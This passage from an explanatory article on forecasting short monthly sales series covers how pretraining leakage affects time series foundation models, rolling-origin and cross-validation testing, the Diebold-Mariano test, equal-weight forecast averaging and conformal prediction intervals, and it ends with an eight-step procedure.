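Comparing a model's accuracy on old and new data cannot isolate the effect of leakage, because the new data may be easier or harder to forecast. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026), the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had a loss about 8% lower on rainfall records from 2024 onwards than on records from the same network of gauges in 2010 to 2014, although it had trained on neither.

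Yang and colleagues therefore compared daily rainfall over the same years from US gauges in one network, some of which are in Chronos's published training files and some of which are not. They matched 299 stretches of 576 days to the files value by value, and took another 300 stretches from gauges outside the files. Chronos read the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the other 64.

About 73% of days were dry, so Chronos's median forecast was usually zero, as TimesFM-3's was for products that rarely sell. This made MASE useless here, so Yang and colleagues instead used the model's training loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the values that occurred.

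If Chronos had memorised the gauges in its training data, its loss would be lower on them than on other gauges. It was slightly higher in all four sizes of the model. Five models from other families, whose published training sources don't include these gauges, also had higher loss on them, so the difference comes from the gauges, not from training. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage from training on the exact record was below about 5% to 6% of the loss. For the 46-million-parameter model, an advantage of 4.8% would mean giving about 10% more probability to the values that occurred. The study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5% or more, so the 5% to 6% limit depends on the measured difference having been in the opposite direction.

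### How many copies does it take?

Yang and colleagues then created leaks on purpose by continuing to train six models on about 10,000 stretches of rainfall, in which they had planted some stretches up to 32 times. The planted stretches were exact copies, near-copies with a correlation of 0.99, or blends with another series. Over ten passes through the data, a model trained on each planted stretch between 10 and 320 times. The table gives the number of exposures after which a model's fit to the planted stretches first improved detectably more than its fit to stretches it had never trained on.

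| Model | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM-1.0 and TimesFM-2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | 10, but not at higher counts |
| Moirai, smallest version | Never | Never | Never |

Chronos's original training involved far less exposure than these levels. Yang and colleagues estimate that it covered each day of a rainfall record about once and almost never included one of the 576-day stretches in full. When they checked the larger Chronos and TimesFM-1.0 after every pass, both needed 8 to 10 exposures to exact copies, and a single exposure had no detectable effect.

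The thresholds are probably lower than those for a leak in ordinary training, because the planted copies made up 19% of the data and came last, with no later training to overwrite them. TimesFM is still a concern because its developers' schedule implies several passes over the training data, and it was the only model family to gain consistently from near-copies and blends. A close relative of a benchmark series in the training data could therefore be enough to raise TimesFM's score on that series.

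### Can both findings be right?

The large effects that Meyer and colleagues report and the small one that Yang and colleagues found measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The gauges outside Chronos's training data were typically 39 km from a gauge in it and recorded many of the same storms, with a median correlation of 0.63. Both groups of gauges could therefore benefit from indirect leakage, and the 5% to 6% limit covers only the extra benefit of training on the exact record. It does not apply to the Madrid and S&P 500 experiments.

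The Moirai results also agree better once model size is considered. The overlap gave an advantage of only 4 points to the smallest Moirai, the only version that Yang and colleagues managed to train stably on planted copies. The 34-point effect in the largest version remains untested. Traffic also repeats from day to day, so training on earlier weeks from the same road sensors may help much more than training on old rainfall. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

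Benchmark data often overlap with pretraining data, but the effect on scores ranges from undetectable to very large, depending on the model, the kind of leakage and the data. The evidence therefore doesn't support lowering all benchmark scores by a standard amount.

Outsiders can look for leaks without access to the training data. Li and colleagues briefly fine-tune a model on a dataset. If the model has already trained on that data, its loss tends to fall quickly while its weights barely move. An easy dataset can have the same effect, so they compare the result with models that have not trained on the data. The method did better than ten detectors adapted from language models, but the evaluation relied on developers' documentation, which may be incomplete, to identify leaked data. Yang and colleagues tried only the weight-movement signal, the weakest part of the method, and it did not identify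 the gauges in Chronos's training data. Even a perfect detector would not show how much a leak changed the score.

A pretrained model cannot have memorised a retailer's private 2025 sales, but it may have trained on other retailers' 2025 figures and so have learned about a shock that hit the whole market. The retailer can avoid this problem by testing the model only on months after its documented training cut-off, or after its release date if the developers give no cut-off.

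## How can a forecast be tested when little data is left to test it on?

The company can't use the same month to both fit a forecast and test it. It has 36 months of data, and a seasonal model needs at least the first 24, because a yearly pattern has to occur twice before software can detect it. Testing a 12-month forecast takes the other 12. That leaves room for one test, a forecast made at the end of month 24 for months 25 to 36.

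The 12 errors from this test provide much less evidence than 12 independent errors would. If a new customer raised sales from month 26 on, that increase would affect every later error. Suppose the gap in error between two methods varies from one test window to the next, and its average is half its standard deviation. The worse method would then win 31% of tests that use one window, 16% of tests that average four independent windows, and 4% of tests that average twelve. Four windows that don't overlap would take 6 years of history, and twelve would take 14.

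The test also gives the methods only 24 months of history, while the real forecast will use 36. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, automatic ETS failed on seasonal ETS series with 24 months of history but did well with 48. A company that tested ETS at month 24 might therefore reject a method that would soon become useful.

### Rolling the forecast origin

Rolling-origin evaluation produces more test forecasts from the last 12 months of a 36-month series. The forecaster fits the model to months 1 to 24 and forecasts the rest, then adds month 25 to the history and forecasts again, repeating this until the history includes month 35. This gives 78 forecasts in total, ranging from 12 forecasts one month ahead and 11 two months ahead down to one forecast 12 months ahead.

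The history can grow with each step or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest month. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners let it grow, especially when series are short. A fixed length makes sense if the early months come from before a break in the series, but the company has hardly any months to spare.

Of the 78 forecasts, 57 look one to six months ahead, so the average error across all 78 mostly reflects short-range accuracy. Twelve forecasts cover month 36 but only one covers month 25, so an unusual final month can determine which method appears most accurate. Comparing methods one horizon at a time is safer, but the record contains almost no evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

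### When shuffling the months is allowed

Ordinary cross-validation uses every observation for both fitting and testing. The forecaster splits the data at random into, say, five groups, fits the model to four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until the model has been tested on every group. An AR(1) on 36 months of data has 35 pairs of neighbouring months, so cross-validation gives 35 one-month-ahead errors, compared with 12 from rolling the origin.

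*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors, even though the model learns from months that come after the ones it has to predict. If the model has captured all the dependence between months, its errors in later months don't help predict its errors in earlier ones. An AR(1) fitted to strongly seasonal sales fails this condition, so cross-validation will underestimate its forecast error.

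Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, document software that uses a Ljung-Box test to check for correlation among the errors. They advise discarding the cross-validated errors if the test finds any. The test can miss correlation in a short record, though. With 35 errors, the correlation at any one lag has to exceed roughly a third to be distinguishable from chance.

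*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends cross-validation for short series and rolling origins for longer ones. It limits cross-validation to stationary series, so the forecaster has to remove any trend or changing level first. It also rules out cross-validation for models such as ETS, which update a level month by month and can't skip the months held out for testing.

*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) disputes the proof. In an AR(1), an unexpected jump in May sales also raises sales in June and July. When May is held out for testing, the model is still fitted to June and July, so its coefficient already depends on the May jump. The resulting bias can differ between models and change which one scores best. It disappears as the record grows, so it matters most for short series, where forecasters have the strongest reason to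 use cross-validation. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size, so the objection is more a reason to distrust narrow wins than to abandon the method.

AICc needs no test data, but it can't be used to compare ETS with ARIMA, because the software calculates their likelihoods in different ways.

### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose two methods have made forecasts for the same n months. The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, starts from the difference between their losses (for example, their squared errors) in each month. It divides the average difference by its standard error. For forecasts h months ahead, neighbouring differences are correlated, so the standard error is the square root of V/n, where

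V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍h₋₁₎)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j months apart.

With few forecasts, this test reports too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the usual correction. The forecaster multiplies the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n)

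and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, instead of the normal distribution.

For 12 independent one-month-ahead differences, the statistic must exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level, so the average difference must exceed 2.20/√12, or about 0.64, of the differences' standard deviation.

| Independent error differences | Smallest significant gap, in standard deviations |
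|---|---|
| 4 | 1.59 |
| 12 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.25 |

Suppose one method misses by 10 units on average and another by 12, and the monthly difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 8. A 17% lower error is worth having, but the gap is only 0.25 standard deviations, so it would take 64 test months to be statistically significant. With 12 test months, the gap would be significant only if it appeared about two and a half times its true size, so a significant result would be misleading too.

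At longer horizons the test can fail completely. With 47 months of history, the company could make twelve overlapping forecasts 12 months ahead. When the number of forecasts equals the number of steps ahead, as it does here, the correction factor and the estimated variance are both exactly zero, so the statistic is zero divided by zero. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the test can also fail when there are more forecasts than steps ahead. For forecasts six steps ahead, the estimated variance was negative in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts and over 40% with 8, which made the statistic impossible to compute. A test by Coroneo and Iacone that estimates the variance differently performed best in the paper's simulations.

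Ebrahim and colleagues planned to use the Diebold-Mariano test on real monthly series, with three forecast origins for each, but dropped it because three origins gave it no power even with the correction. Instead, they averaged each series' errors over its origins and compared methods across 1,000 series.

### Judging a method by its record on other series

The company can do the same on a smaller scale by running the test from month 24 on each of its 40 products. If the results are independent, the chance of choosing the worse method falls from 31% to below 0.1%. However, products share good and bad months. With a correlation of 0.2 between their results, 40 products give about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, and the chance of a wrong choice is 14%.

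The company can also use older products to correct the mismatch in history length. If a product has at least 48 months on record, the company can forecast months 37 to 48 from the first 36, which is the same task it faces with the newer product.

The method that is best on average across a group of products may be the wrong one for an unusual product. Partial pooling offers a sensible compromise by combining the product's own test result with the group's average. Let v² be the variance between products in the true accuracy gap between two methods, and u² the variance of the gap measured in a single test window around that product's true gap. The product's own result then gets a weight of v²/(v² + u²), and the group's average gets the rest. If v is half of u, the product's own result gets a weight of only 20%.

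Results from a group of series help more with some choices between methods than with others. Across the 1,000 series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 beat seasonal naive on 80%, so it is clearly the safer of the two for a single monthly series. It beat ARIMA on only 52.6%, so choosing it over ARIMA for a single series is little better than a coin toss.

Even simulated series that closely resemble a real one may not show which model will forecast it better. For each M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues found the ten simulated series most similar to it in predictability, trend, seasonality and short-run correlation, and used them to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results, no better than giving every series the same prediction.

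Learning from real series has worked better. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes FFORMA, which came second in the M4 competition. It uses 42 features of a series to weight nine classical methods, and it learned the weights from many series at once. In the comparison by Ebrahim and colleagues, its MASE was 0.889, against 0.929 for a plain average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA. Those series had a median history of 281 months, so the gain may not carry over to series with only 36. The M4 data also include no products that sell only occasionally, so good results on M4 don't show how a method will handle such products.

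### Averaging instead of choosing

If the data can't identify the best method, the forecaster can average several. Suppose two unbiased methods have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12 units and a correlation of 0.6. If the first has weight w, the combined forecast has a squared error of

100w² + 144(1 − w)² + 144w(1 − w)

Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights gives a mean squared error of 97, slightly less than the better method's 100 and far less than the worse method's 144. A forecaster who chose one method from a single test, and chose wrongly 31% of the time, would average about 114. Averaging helps because the two methods' errors partly cancel and the forecaster doesn't need to know which method is better. At this correlation, though, the average does worse than the better method if the other method's typical error is more than 23% larger.

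The best weight here is 0.72 on the first method, which gives a squared error of 92.2. In practice the forecaster has to estimate that weight from past errors, which increases the squared error. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the increase in the case most favourable to estimation. With m methods and T past errors, it is the best achievable squared error times (m − 1)/T. For two methods and 12 errors, the increase is 7.7.

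| Forecast | Weights known | Weights estimated from 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better method alone | 100 | – |
| Equal weights | 97 | 97 |
| Weights in inverse proportion to squared error | 93.9 | about 95 |
| Best weights | 92.2 | 99.8 |

With 12 past errors, the "best" weights do worse than equal ones, and they need 20 errors to match them. Weights that ignore the correlation between the methods do better because the forecaster has less to estimate. Smith and Wallis (2009) support ignoring it for this reason in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. But the gain over equal weights is only about 2%, and it requires 12 independent errors at the horizon being forecast, which the company has only for forecasts one month ahead.

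Economists call the strong record of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle, since weights fitted to the data should do better. Smith and Wallis attribute it to error in estimating the weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues add in *The forecast combination puzzle* that estimated weights can bias the combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and that the combination may be less accurate than a single method. Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gain from ideal weights is small. Elliott and Liao checked this with professional forecasts of US GDP, using 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had covered more than 40 of the same periods. Equal weights beat estimated ones out of sample in about half of the groups.

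*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that errors in the methods' parameters outweigh any difference the weights make, and that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no noise. That approximation suits large samples. With a dozen errors, the noise from estimating the weights is plainly visible in the table. Both explanations favor equal weights for a short series.

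The evidence on short series mostly supports simple averaging. In the earlier test on 24 months of real M4 data, the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA beat each method alone by 3% to 7%. The network that Montero-Manso and Scharth trained to combine ETS and ARIMA was barely better than a plain average. In simulations, however, one failing method could spoil the average, and taking the median of the three forecasts didn't help. *Forecast combinations* describes a better safeguard, which removes any method that does worse than a simple benchmark and then removes one method from any pair whose errors are highly correlated.

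### Intervals from a handful of errors

Short records make prediction intervals too narrow when the software treats estimated parameters as exact. Suppose sales vary around a constant mean with normally distributed noise, and the forecaster has 12 months of data. An interval of 1.96 estimated standard deviations either side of the average contains the next month's sales about 91% of the time instead of 95%. The right multiplier is 2.29, which allows for errors in the estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation. Estimating more parameters widens the gap, as in the earlier example of the fitted trend. Averaged over the nine simulated processes of Ebrahim and colleagues, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained the actual value less than 80% of the time with 24 months of data, and reached 80% only with 96 months or more.

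Conformal intervals use a forecasting method's own past errors on months it wasn't fitted to, called calibration errors, so they need no formula for parameter uncertainty. The simplest version sorts the sizes of n such errors and uses one of the largest as the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval.

If the next forecast error and the n past ones are equally likely to fall in any order of size, the next has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. An interval that extends the largest past error on either side of the forecast therefore misses 1/(n + 1) of the time. With 9 calibration errors its coverage is 90%, and with 19 it is 95%. With 18 it is only 94.7%, so no finite interval built this way can guarantee 95%. Because the argument uses only the ranks of the errors, it needs no assumption about the shape of the noise.

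The company has 12 one-month errors. That is enough for a 90% interval, which extends as far as the largest error, but not for a 95% interval, which needs at least 19. At horizon h the company has only 13 − h errors, so it can build 90% intervals only up to four months ahead, where nine errors remain. Getting 19 errors at a 12-month horizon would take 54 months of history, and those errors would overlap heavily.

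The guaranteed coverage is also an average over many possible sets of calibration errors. With 19 errors in each set, one set in ten gives an interval whose true coverage is below 89%.

The guarantee no longer holds when errors depend on one another over time, because some orderings of the errors are then more likely than others. If errors drift like a random walk, the newest of 20 is the highest about 13% of the time instead of 5%. A change in volatility is worse. If the noise doubles after the 19 calibration errors, an interval meant to cover 95% of outcomes covers about 70%. The company can add errors from the other 40 products to a short list after scaling them by each product's typical error, but errors from the same month share that month's shocks.

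It is also hard to check someone else's interval with so little data. Pretrained models' 80% intervals were too narrow on data from 2026, and the company might want to know whether that holds for its product. If an interval contained six or fewer of 12 independent outcomes, that would cast serious doubt on the 80%. But an interval with a true coverage of 70% would contain that few only 12% of the time.

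### A procedure for one short series

1. **Start with forecasts that estimate almost nothing.** Run seasonal naive and the average of the last 12 months from every origin between months 24 and 35, and record the errors separately for each horizon. A later method has to beat these.
2. **Average ETS, ARIMA and Theta with equal weights.** Look at which models the software selected. If sales clearly repeat each year and ETS or ARIMA left the seasonal pattern out, replace that member with seasonal naive.
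3. **Add known events and growth limits.** Forecast with and without each feature, and compare its estimated effect with what the company knows, since a promotion that appears to lower sales is probably a fitting error. For a growth ceiling, try a much higher and a much lower one. If the forecast for the months that matter changes a lot, the ceiling is deciding it.
4. **Write down any prior before looking at the sales.** A manager who has already seen the 36 months will count them twice. As each new month arrives, compare its probability under the prior with its probability under a vaguer one.
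5. **Pool with the other products.** Hide the last 12 months of all 40, forecast them with and without pooling, and count how many products got worse as well as how much the average improved. If this product is among the worst affected and the company knows of a reason, reduce its weight on the group.
6. **Try a pretrained model.** Test it only on months after its training cut-off, on all the products together, and with the same history that the other methods receive.
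7. **Average the methods that survive, again with equal weights.** Use past errors for the intervals at the horizons with at least nine of them. Beyond that, use a formula that includes parameter uncertainty and treat the result as a lower limit on the width.
8. **Save every forecast before the outcome is known.** Each month then adds an honest error at every horizon for each of the 40 products. Decide in advance how large a gap, over how many months, would justify switching methods, so that one bad December doesn't make the decision.
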